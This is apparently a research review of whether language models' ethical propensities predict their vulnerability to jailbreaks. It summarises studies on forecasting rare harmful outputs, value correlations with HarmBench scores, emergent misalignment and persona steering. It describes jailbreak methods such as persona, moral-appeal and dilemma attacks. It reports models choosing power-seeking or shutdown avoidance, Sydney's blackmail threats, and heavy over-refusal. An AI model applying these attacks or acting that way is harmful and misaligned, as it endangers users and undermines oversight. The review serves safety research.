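Developers face a similar problem when they test a model before release, because they may try a few thousand requests but users will send billions. If a million requests a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give about one harmful answer a day, but a test with 1,000 requests would almost certainly find none.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating the probability of a bad response to each request, even if none occurs. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), that is easier to extrapolate. Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate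 how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce a bad response.

Researchers tested this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 requests to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 was to produce harmful output, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test that counted any response containing a key term, the method correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

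Jones and colleagues also forecast choices that are closer to ethical propensities. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using many system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The questions were artificial, but the results show that researchers can estimate how likely rare unethical choices are, in addition to rare harmful answers.

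The method requires the test requests to come from the same distribution as later requests. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers, or invents a new kind of jailbreak, breaks this assumption. The ten highest scores also vary by chance from one test set to another. The researchers checked forecasts only for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the test set.

Estimating each probability can take thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a copy of the model whose activations they have pushed towards harmful answers, then correcting for the change. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, they count each appearance of that answer as a thousandth of an appearance. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026)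 proposes a different way to sample rare events and suggests using the results in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

These sampling methods require access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use them on most closed models. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

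### What the theory predicts about ethics

According to the mixture argument, the gap between a lax model and a strict one widens and then disappears as an attack gets longer. In the table above, the two models differ by 1 percentage point with no prompt, by 98 points after 18 sentences and by almost nothing after 40. Researchers could therefore find a large link between propensity and vulnerability with a moderate attack, but no link in the same models with a very strong one. They would learn more by measuring how much context it takes to make each model produce harmful output than by comparing ASRs for a single attack.

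Questionnaires are poorly suited to such a study. If asked how likely they were to falsify an invoice, a model with a 1% propensity and one with a 0.0001% propensity would probably both answer "extremely unlikely" and get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers would have to estimate the probability of rare choices, for example by giving each model the same dilemma thousands of times.

The theory also concerns the propensity for the particular behaviour the attacker wants. It doesn't establish whether a model that tolerates petty dishonesty has a larger *a* for fraud, let alone for weapons. Even if it does, *b* may vary between models. If the training that improves a model's ethics also raises *b*, the more ethical model could be just as easy to jailbreak.

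Any link between a model's ethical propensities and its harmful output should be strongest for attacks that use personas, long runs of examples or repeated plain requests, and weakest for those that use ciphers or false claims about the facts. Comparing these attacks on the same models would help test the theory, because general differences in the quality of safety training would probably affect how well ciphers work too.

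## Do ethical propensities predict vulnerability?

We know of no study comparing models' attack success rates (ASRs) with their scores on EDRAS, the ethical questionnaire that Zeng and colleagues wrote. Studies using other measures have found moderate correlations between some of a model's values and its safety, but differences in developers and training could explain much of these correlations. Some evidence even suggests that moral concern can make a model easier to attack.

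### Values and HarmBench scores

Chiu and colleagues compared 28 models' Elo ratings for 16 values, based on the models' choices in written dilemmas, with their HarmBench scores. These scores came from a public leaderboard run by Stanford University, where a higher score means a safer model. A positive correlation therefore means that models that give a value more weight tend to be safer.

| Value | Correlation with safety | Value | Correlation with safety |
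|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 | Protection | −0.11 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 | Creativity | −0.11 |
| Respect | 0.40 | Wisdom | −0.12 |
| Freedom | 0.36 | Adaptability | −0.24 |
| Equal treatment | 0.29 | Cooperation | −0.32 |
| Professionalism | 0.24 | Care | −0.48 |
| Justice | 0.16 | Learning | −0.49 |
| Communication | 0.02 | Sustainability | −0.55 |

Six of these correlations are statistically significant at the 5% level. Privacy, Truthfulness and Respect correlate with greater safety, while Care, Learning and Sustainability correlate with less. Chiu and colleagues conclude that a model's values could give early warning of risks that the dilemmas don't cover, such as the model helping with cybercrime or biological weapons.

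These correlations are moderate. The models' Privacy ranking accounts for about a quarter (0.51²) of the variation in their safety ranking. With 28 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.75, so the true correlation could be weak or strong.

Even if none of the 16 values were related to safety, we would expect about one to reach the 5% significance level by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 16 tests and 28 models, a correlation then has to be beyond about ±0.54 to pass, and only Sustainability does, narrowly.

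That correction is strict, and six significant results are a lot more than one. But the 16 results aren't independent, because Elo ratings are relative. If safer models favour Privacy, their ratings for other values must be lower on average, which pushes the other correlations down. The six results may reflect only one or two real differences between the models.

The results also show no clear ethical pattern. The strongest correlation is between favouring sustainability and being willing to help a hacker, and there is no obvious reason for it. Chiu and colleagues suggest that exploratory values, such as Learning, Creativity and Adaptability, may lead a model to get around its safety training. In their dilemmas, actions associated with Creativity were 2.89 times as likely as other actions to involve seeking power. But Creativity has almost no correlation with HarmBench scores, and Adaptability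 has only a weak one.

These results may also not concern jailbreaks at all, because testers can send HarmBench's requests either plainly or as part of an attack. If the leaderboard's testers sent them plainly, the correlations are about harmful output in ordinary use.

### Developers and training data as common causes

Models from the same developer tend to have similar HarmBench scores. In the data that Chiu and colleagues used, three Claude models scored between 84.3 and 98.1, while three Mistral models scored between 45.1 and 52.1. A developer also tends to train all its models towards similar values, so differences between developers could produce the correlations. Because models from the same developer are similar, the 28 models provide less evidence than 28 unrelated models would, so the confidence interval for Privacy is too narrow.

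If valuing privacy itself made a model safer, then among models from the same developer, those with higher Privacy ratings should also be safer. This is true of the three Mistral models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet has higher ratings for Privacy, Truthfulness and Respect than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3 Opus, and a worse HarmBench score (84.3, against 98.1 and 97.4). Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite has a Privacy rating about 100 points below that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a better HarmBench score (72.2, against 62.6). These examples are too few to show that the link disappears within developers, but they are a good reason to check.

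Models given the same safety training can still differ in how vulnerable they are to jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small, one-billion-weight base models. Other researchers had pretrained these on 25 different collections of text, with three runs per collection that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the text. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often each model failed to refuse.

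The choice of pretraining text accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the later training examples for 19%. The 95% interval for the first figure is wide, from 12% to 70%, but it excludes zero. Pretraining text could easily affect how a model answers ethical questions too, since the model learns from it how people talk about right and wrong. It is therefore another possible common cause, but outsiders can seldom check it because developers rarely publish their data.

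### Predicting vulnerability from ordinary answers

Researchers can also predict a model's vulnerability without asking it anything about ethics. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 developers. The prompts were the final messages of longer jailbreak conversations, and 254 of them were harmless questions that resembled harmful ones.

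Helm and colleagues converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then calculated how differently any two models behaved:

distance(A, B) = √((d₁² + d₂² + ... + dₘ²) / m),

where m is the number of prompts and dⱼ is the distance between the two models' embedded responses to prompt j. From these distances they drew a kind of map, with up to 16 dimensions, on which models that respond alike are close together. To predict a new model's ASR, they looked at the ASRs of models in the same part of the map.

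Helm and colleagues tested this on the 79 models with complete data, repeatedly using 50 of them to make predictions about the other 29. One task was to pick out the most vulnerable quarter of the models. They measured success with AUPRC, a statistic that is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.25 for a random one. With 50 prompts, the map alone achieved 0.87. Adding the new model's own ASR on those 50 prompts raised this to 0.94.

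The combined method, which scored 0.94, was the best predictor of vulnerability, but it relied mostly on attacking the new model 50 times and counting the successes. It put 84% of its weight on the resulting ASR. The map was more useful when there were very few prompts, scoring 0.67 with only five, compared with 0.59 for counting successes.

The harmless questions are more relevant to ethical propensities. Helm and colleagues found that a map drawn from answers to these questions alone predicted attack success rates about as well as one drawn from answers about a typical harmful subject. They conclude that the map captures a "general behavioral posture", and that developers may be able to assess a model's safety without showing it harmful content.

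This posture could include ethics, since a model's values might affect how it answers almost anything. But an embedding also reflects length, tone, formatting and stock phrases, which depend heavily on how a developer trains its models. Two models trained on similar example answers will probably write and refuse alike, whatever their values. The harmless questions also resembled harmful ones, so over-refusal could predict a low ASR even if ethics played no part.

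The way Helm and colleagues measured ASR adds to the problem. They relied mainly on a keyword judge, and they counted blocked responses as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of zero, but mostly because it returned brief content-filter messages instead of explaining why it declined. (The results were similar with a model judge, although the average ASR fell from 51% to 23%.)

A model's developer doesn't fully explain its ASR. One of the study's simpler methods predicts a model's ASR from the average of other models by the same developer, and the combined method did better with as few as five prompts. The map also helped the researchers choose defences. They found the best example of a refusal to put before each prompt for one model, then tried that example on other models. By the keyword judge, an example from the nearest model on the map reduced the ASR by 33 percentage points, compared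 with 29 points for one from a random model by the same developer. By the model judge, the two reductions differed by only about one point.

The same researchers tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts. Another model wrote the prompts to resemble real uses, such as giving the assistant a role, a tone or a set of safety rules. The ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. All 100 versions had the same weights, so anything fixed in the weights, including any fixed ethical propensity, can't account for the range. It would be useful to give each version an ethics questionnaire too. If the scores stayed the same while the ASR varied more than threefold, the questionnaire would be a poor guide to the safety of any product built on the model.

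These results suggest a shared training style more than an ethical propensity. A fairer test of the ethical explanation would add a separate measure of ethics to the prediction and check whether it became more accurate.

### Are models weakest on the subjects they treat most lightly?

Comparing one model's responses across topics avoids the differences between developers. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) examines whether jailbreaks work better on topics that models treat as less harmful. It compares requests for sensitive information (such as somebody's passport number), for help with malicious acts, and for hateful or discriminatory content.

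Harandizadeh and colleagues measured how seriously models take each subject using scores from a preference model that Anthropic had trained to predict which responses people would find less harmful. The scores covered nearly 39,000 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful output from early AI assistants. Among the most successful attempts, the preference model rated conversations about private information as less harmful than those about the other two subjects. The researchers then sent 667 requests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 using two jailbreak techniques, one based on competing objectives and the other on mismatched generalisation. All three models were most vulnerable to the requests for sensitive information.

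The hypothesis predicts this, but the evidence is weak. The severity ratings came from Anthropic's preference model, and none of the three attacked models was Anthropic's, although Llama 2's safety training used the same collection of conversations. With only three subjects, the mildest also has a one in three chance of being the most vulnerable even if severity makes no difference.

A larger problem is that the models hadn't been refusing most of the requests for sensitive information. When Harandizadeh and colleagues made these requests without a jailbreak, GPT-4 declined to help with about 21% of them, and for 77% it replied that it didn't have the information. A jailbreak that discourages such replies could lead a model to make up a passport number, which the classifier would count as following the instruction even though it violates nobody's privacy. The models may therefore have looked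 more vulnerable on this subject because they invented facts.

Newer work suggests that a model's vulnerability is largely similar across subjects. Helm and colleagues drew a separate map of the models for each of 12 subjects, and any of these maps helped to predict attack success rates on the others. The map based on requests for sexual content predicted them best. Subject still matters somewhat, because subjects with similar wording produced similar maps (a correlation of 0.65). But if a model that is vulnerable on fraud tends to be vulnerable on everything, its attitude to fraud in particular explains less of that vulnerability.

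Which jailbreak prompts succeed against a model also depends on chance differences between pretraining runs, which matter much more than the choice of pretraining text. Chang and colleagues compared how often pairs of models failed on each prompt. After correction for sampling noise, the correlation between failure rates was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different text.

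The effect was so strong that the researchers could use a model's failure rates on 50 random prompts to identify which of the 75 pretraining runs it came from 98% of the time. They also repeated one run with the same seed on their own hardware, and the new models were barely more similar to the original than models trained with a different seed. Tiny numerical differences between computers were apparently enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

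Ethics probably doesn't explain differences that come from rounding errors, though rounding errors may change a model's values slightly. A researcher who finds that a model is weakest on tax fraud, for example, should check a second training run before concluding that its developer taught it to be lax about taxes. Randomness matters less for whole subjects than for single prompts, because averaging over many prompts removes some of it. Even models pretrained on different text mostly failed on the same prompts.

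Two studies also provide direct counterexamples. Several models in the medical-ethics tests by Huang and colleagues failed every time, despite their ethical objections to the plain questions. The three Claude models that Franco tested were each weakest on a different subject, although they share a developer and probably much of their ethical training. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to ask each model how serious it considers many subjects, then attack it on all of them. They would also need to know how much safety training covered each subject, which only the developer is likely to know.

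### When moral concern makes a model easier to attack

A model with better ethics may sometimes be easier to jailbreak, if the attacker can exploit its moral concern. The assumption so far has been that such a model should be harder to jailbreak.

In *BiasJailbreak*, Lee and Seong (2024) changed only the social group named in a jailbreak prompt. On GPT-4o, the success rate differed by 20% between non-binary and cisgender keywords, and by 16% between black and white ones. In general, attacks succeeded more often when the prompt named a marginalised group. Lee and Seong attribute these differences to biases that developers introduce, partly on purpose, when they train models to be safe and considerate.

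This comparison is cleaner than most because the model, the harmful request and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. It shows that a morally irrelevant word can affect whether an attack works, but not that the model was being sympathetic. Even innocent rewording can greatly change how likely a harmful answer is, so these keywords may have had an effect unrelated to moral concern.

The five models that Khorramrouz and colleagues attacked with moral appeals provide a more direct comparison. Before the attacks, the researchers gave each model the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a 32-item psychological test. It scores how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each from 0 to 5. They asked every item six times, with the answer options in a different order each time.

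| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.61 | 4.83 | 2.75 | 3.17 | 2.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.36 | 4.67 | 2.64 | 2.78 | 1.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.06 | 4.56 | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.84 | 4.53 | 2.42 | 2.22 | 1.75 |
| Grok 3 | 3.61 | 4.17 | 3.44 | 3.42 | 2.00 |

GPT-4.1 was the least vulnerable of the five models, although it had the second-lowest care score. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most vulnerable, although it had the second-highest care score. If a high care score protected a model against jailbreaks, we would expect the reverse.

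Five models are too few to establish a correlation in either direction, because with a sample that small, a rank correlation has to be perfect to be significant at the 5% level. GPT-4.1 may also just tend to give low ratings. Its scores were the lowest of the five for loyalty, authority and sanctity, and the second lowest for fairness. If we subtract each model's average score for loyalty, authority and sanctity from its score for care, GPT-4.1 moves to the middle of the five.

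Still, the result agrees with what Chiu and colleagues found by a different method. DeepSeek V3 ranked Care much higher than GPT-4.1 did in their dilemmas, but its HarmBench score was far worse (49.7 against 91.7). Across all 28 models, those that gave Care more weight tended to be less safe. One possible reason is that a model that gives Care more weight will help a user who invents a person in need. But the comparison again involves models from different developers, which differ in many other ways.

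Grok 3, the model with the lowest score for care, answered 10% of the harmful requests when Khorramrouz and colleagues sent them without any attack. The other four models answered none. Low concern for others may therefore go with more harmful output in ordinary use, while high concern makes moral appeals more effective. This pattern would contradict Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that a model's ethical failings matter especially under attack, at least for attacks that appeal to conscience.

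Khorramrouz and colleagues propose another explanation. They found that the harmful requests in three common benchmarks mostly violate care and fairness, the two foundations that all five models rated highest. But about 70% of the moral appeals in their attack invoked liberty or authority. They suggest that models are good at detecting harm to the values they emphasise, and more easily persuaded by appeals to the others. This is plausible, but the attack used those appeals because a model rated them the most suitable, so their frequency doesn't show how well they worked. The questionnaire also doesn't measure liberty, so there are no liberty scores to compare with the models' vulnerability.

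Attacks that present a request as an ethical dilemma also work on many but not all models. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) report success rates from 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 87% on GLM-4-Plus. On four of the eight models they tested, their attack was the most successful of nine. On three of the models, they also compared dilemmas based on four ethical theories, including utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. All four versions had success rates between 46% and 79%, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on a weakness in one moral outlook.

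Chua, Thai and colleagues argue that the ability to reason about moral trade-offs makes a model vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't fit this view well. It reasons about dilemmas at length, and in Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas it often worried about honesty and reversed its first answer. Yet the ethical-dilemma attack succeeded on it only 14% of the time, compared with 37% for another multi-turn attack that doesn't use dilemmas. A model can evidently discuss whether an act would be justified without agreeing to help with it.

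This suggests that ethical tests may measure the wrong thing for this kind of attack. They measure a model's values, but an attacker who uses a moral appeal usually accepts those values and lies about the facts. A more useful test would measure how easily a model can be convinced that a harmful act is the only way to prevent something worse, and whether it still refuses to help once convinced.

### What a direct test would need

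Part of the data for a direct test of EDRAS already exists. Eight models completed the questionnaire in 2024, and the collection that Helm and colleagues attacked includes versions of five of them. Three of the eight also appear in the HarmBench comparison, where their results don't match the hypothesis very well:

| Model | EDRAS (higher is more permissive) | HarmBench (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
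| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.08 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.24 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.06 | 67.7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the strictest answers of the three models but had the worst safety score. There is currently too little evidence to say whether ethical propensities predict vulnerability. The table covers only three models, and the two sets of researchers may have used different versions of them.

Giving EDRAS to all 79 models in the study by Helm and colleagues would be a big improvement. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of that size would have roughly a three in four chance of detecting it. The real chance would be lower because models from the same developer aren't independent and some older versions are no longer available. Researchers would also have to compare models from the same developer and check whether EDRAS predicts anything that a model's over-refusal rate doesn't.

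Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model's description of its own risk-taking can change without a clear change in its behaviour. If stated ethics are just as loosely connected to behaviour, a model's EDRAS score may only weakly predict what it does under attack.

EDRAS, with 106 questions, would also have to compete with shorter tests. The combined method of Helm and colleagues used only 10 prompts and achieved an AUPRC of 0.84 at finding the most vulnerable quarter of models, without anyone having to infer the models' values from their answers. A developer who only wants an early warning would probably do better to try a handful of jailbreaks on the model. The questionnaire would be worth adding if it revealed weaknesses that those jailbreaks missed, such as a tolerance for kinds of fraud that no benchmark covers.

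The 150 small models might be more useful than the 79 large ones for understanding causes. Chang and colleagues have released the small models' weights, along with labels for how each model responded to each prompt. All the small models had the same kind of safety training, and any two that share a collection of pretraining text differ only by chance. If, among models that share this text, those that made worse ethical choices also failed more often under attack, neither the developer nor the data could explain it. The main difficulty is that models with a billion weights may be too small to answer ethical questions consistently.

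## What happens when a model's propensities are changed

Researchers can avoid the problems of comparing different models by changing the values or character of a single model and testing it before and after. Most such experiments find that the change affects how much harmful output the model produces. But few include jailbreaks, and the most relevant one also trained the model to withstand attacks, which makes its result hard to interpret.

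### Training a model to express a value

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to instil 15 values in eight open models. They took public datasets of paired answers for preference training and had a language model list the values each answer expressed. To instil honesty, for example, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed honesty and trained the model to prefer that answer, even if the original raters had preferred the other. They trained a separate copy of each model for each value and gave each copy a system prompt telling it to express that value.

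The researchers then sent the copies harmful requests from AdvBench. Copies trained for honesty, empathy, legality or privacy refused more often than the original models, on average, and copies trained for violence or deception refused less often. Training for creativity lowered refusals the most. The requests used no jailbreak, so the results concern harmful output in ordinary use.

Creativity may have had a larger effect than violence because training mostly failed to instil violence. When writing about political topics, the violence copies expressed violence in only 3.5% of their answers and the deception copies expressed deception in 9.4%, while the creativity copies expressed creativity in 21.9%. There were also only 637 training pairs for violence, compared with 66,509 for empathy.

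The results are harder to interpret because Arora and colleagues measured refusals with both the training and the system prompt in place. In the fully post-trained version of OLMo 2, the intended value appeared in 2.7% of answers with neither, 3.9% with the training alone and 53.8% with the system prompt alone. For fully post-trained models like this one, the change in refusals therefore probably comes more from the system prompt than from the training. Some of the training pairs also came from datasets built for safety training, so they may have taught the models to refuse as well as to express a value.

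*Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained 154 copies of Llama 2 7B, each to argue and answer survey questions like a person with a particular mix of values. The values came from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which has ten, including power, hedonism, benevolence and universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and nature). Of the mixes, 140 came from real respondents to the European Social Survey, and the other 14 were extreme cases, such as a person who cares only about power.

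On a standard test in which a model continues provocative sentences, the probability of toxic text was 17.0% for the original model and averaged 30.9% for the 154 retrained copies. Toxicity rose even though an automated scorer rated only 5 of the more than 8,000 training texts as potentially toxic. Retraining does not always make a model more toxic, since copies trained on general instructions or grammar correction became less toxic than the original.

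The results for individual values are less intuitive. Copies that gave more weight to power produced more hate speech but gave less harmful help with deception and violence. Copies that gave more weight to universalism, perhaps the most admirable of the ten values, gave more harmful answers about deception. When the researchers told these copies to disregard universalism, the harmfulness of their answers about deception fell from 3.43 to 2.69 on a five-point scale. Telling them to be safe lowered it only to 2.91. So admirable values don't reliably make a model safer, as the correlation between Care and lower safety scores also suggested.

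The original Llama 2 model scored 3.51 on the same requests about deception and 4.31 on requests for adult content. It rarely refused requests, which left an attacker little to overcome, so this experiment also measures harmful output without a jailbreak.

### Training on character and then attacking

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the causal claim. They trained models on 66 short statements about personality. The models learned to agree with 45 of them, such as one about choosing words with care, and to disagree with the other 21, which expressed malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. None described a harmful request. During training, an algorithm pushed the models towards the wrong answer by altering their activations, and the models learned to give the right one anyway.

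The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench before and after this training. Like GCG, AutoDAN and AutoPrompt automatically search for a prompt that jailbreaks the model.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| GCG | 27% | 0% | 40% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 12% | 0% | 7% | 6% |
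| AutoPrompt | 18% | 0% | 17% | 12% |
| PAIR | 25% | 3% | 15% | 11% |
| TAP | 26% | 6% | 21% | 20% |

The training greatly reduced the success of every attack on Llama 3. TAP succeeded 9 percentage points more often than a plain request before the training, and only 1 point more often after it. The training made little difference to Llama 2, which already refused nearly all plain requests.

Le and colleagues also trained a copy of Llama 3 on the same statements with the answers reversed, so that it agreed with the malicious ones and rejected the conscientious ones. TAP succeeded against this copy 38% of the time and against the original model 26% of the time. The training procedure was the same, so the traits themselves seem to have affected how vulnerable the model was.

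But the model with good traits also refused 97.3% of requests in a test of harmless requests that look harmful. Le and colleagues present this as an improvement on an earlier method, which had a refusal rate of 99.6%. At either rate, a model refuses almost anything that looks suspicious, which would lower attack success rates whatever its ethics. The researchers didn't test the model's choices in ethical dilemmas, so we don't know whether its ethical propensities changed.

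*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports a larger improvement in a stronger model. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score on 100 jailbreak prompts from 0.22 to 0.84, where higher is safer, which put it close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (0.88). But the paper compares the fine-tuned model with the original GPT-4o and other finished models, not with a copy fine-tuned on something morally neutral. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the preferences rather than from other effects of fine-tuning, such as a change in the style of the answers.

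### Misaligned models that still refuse

Training can also make a model's propensities worse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

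Later papers have reproduced this result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that the same kind of training made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned. In a replication with GPT-4o, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception. It also found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). However, a model that starts with a high score has more room to drop, and the paper acknowledges that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

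Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested the results on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice, for instance, couldn't score badly just by giving more of it. For each behaviour they calculated

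shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model gives deceptive answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the shift is 0.5, because the rate rose by half the difference between 60% and 100%. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these copies hardly changed.

| Model | Average shift | Shift for dangerous content | Shift for weapons of mass destruction | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
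|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | 0.176 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | 0.080 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.036 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | 0.035 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | 0.024 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | 0.053 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.000 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Most of the models behaved clearly worse, but none of their refusal rates fell by more than 6.3 points. By contrast, *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models to comply cut refusals of harmful requests by 62.3% in ordinary assistants and by 45.3% in reasoning models. The two studies used different models and requests, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is very large.

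A model's bad propensities are therefore distinct from its willingness to comply with harmful requests. A bookkeeping model trained to comply would write a false invoice for anyone who asked, but might otherwise keep honest books. An emergently misaligned model might falsify the books without being asked, yet still refuse a plain request for a false invoice. The difference is clearest in the two Gemma 3 models, which behaved worse after training but refused slightly more often.

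The separation is only partial. The change in refusal rate is an average over all eight behaviours, four of which, such as hallucination, are not mainly about refusing. If the whole change came from the other four, Ministral's refusal rate on those would have dropped by about 13 points. Dangerous content also became much more common in some models, because a model can replace a safe answer with a harmful one without changing how often it refuses. Bad propensities therefore led to more harmful output, though mostly not by reducing refusals.

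Weapons of mass destruction had the smallest shifts of the eight behaviours. This supports the earlier doubt about whether a model's tolerance for ordinary misconduct is a good predictor of its willingness to help with the gravest harms.

Ministral also became less capable and less coherent, which may account for part of its high score. Qwen3.8 27B may have avoided the effect only because the fine-tuning method applied to less of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

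The effect can also depend on superficial features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. If a model's propensities change this easily, a test of them may be out of date after the next round of fine-tuning.

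### Changing the persona

Researchers can also change how a model behaves by giving it another persona, without retraining it. Zeng and colleagues gave the model Moonshot v1 their ethical questionnaire, EDRAS, under different personas. Higher scores are more permissive, and the model scored 16.31 as a teacher, 37.87 as a politician and 48.35 as someone with a junior college education. These scores vary more than those of the eight models that completed the questionnaire without a persona.

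Zeng and colleagues interpret these differences as stereotypes, and they are surely right. The model was predicting how a politician would answer, which it can do without sharing that politician's ethics. Its usual answers may also be predictions, so an EDRAS score describes a persona at least as much as it describes a model.

A chatbot's persona can also change when nobody intends it to. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 took on an alter ego called Sydney, declared its love for users and threatened them with blackmail. The paper identifies directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Researchers can use these directions to monitor the assistant's character and control changes in it.

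*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how harmful output changes with a model's persona. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations. They then took the difference between the average activations for the default assistant and for the roles. This difference is a direction, the "assistant axis", which indicates how close a model currently is to its usual character.

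Persona jailbreaks were very effective on these models. In tests of 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it, the models gave harmful responses between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Without the persona, they did so between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time.

In another test, the model first answered an unrelated question in one of the roles and then received a harmful question. The further the role had taken it from the default assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model. The model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the default assistant.

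To see whether drift from the assistant contributes to harmful output, Lu and colleagues prevented it. If h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the assistant axis and t for a chosen minimum, they replaced h with

h − v × min(h·v − t, 0).

The method changes nothing while the model's activations stay close enough to the assistant (h·v is at least t). If they drift further away, it moves them back until h·v equals t. Applied to several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the method cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. Given the original success rates, more than a quarter of the attacks would still have succeeded.

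Emergent misalignment may also work partly through personas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers broke models' activations down into features and found one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that misalignment training strengthens features related to jailbreak personas and deception, and weakens features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

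A model can play a harmful persona without giving equally harmful answers. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) describes training that made such personas' responses less harmful while keeping the model mostly in character. Developers may therefore be able to give a model some values that persist when it plays another character.

### What a jailbroken answer shows about a model's values

An attacker may get a model to explain how to make a weapon even though the model condemns such help when asked about it directly. People disagree about whether this shows that the model never acquired the values its developer wanted, that a different character is speaking, or that the attacker has deceived a well-meaning assistant.

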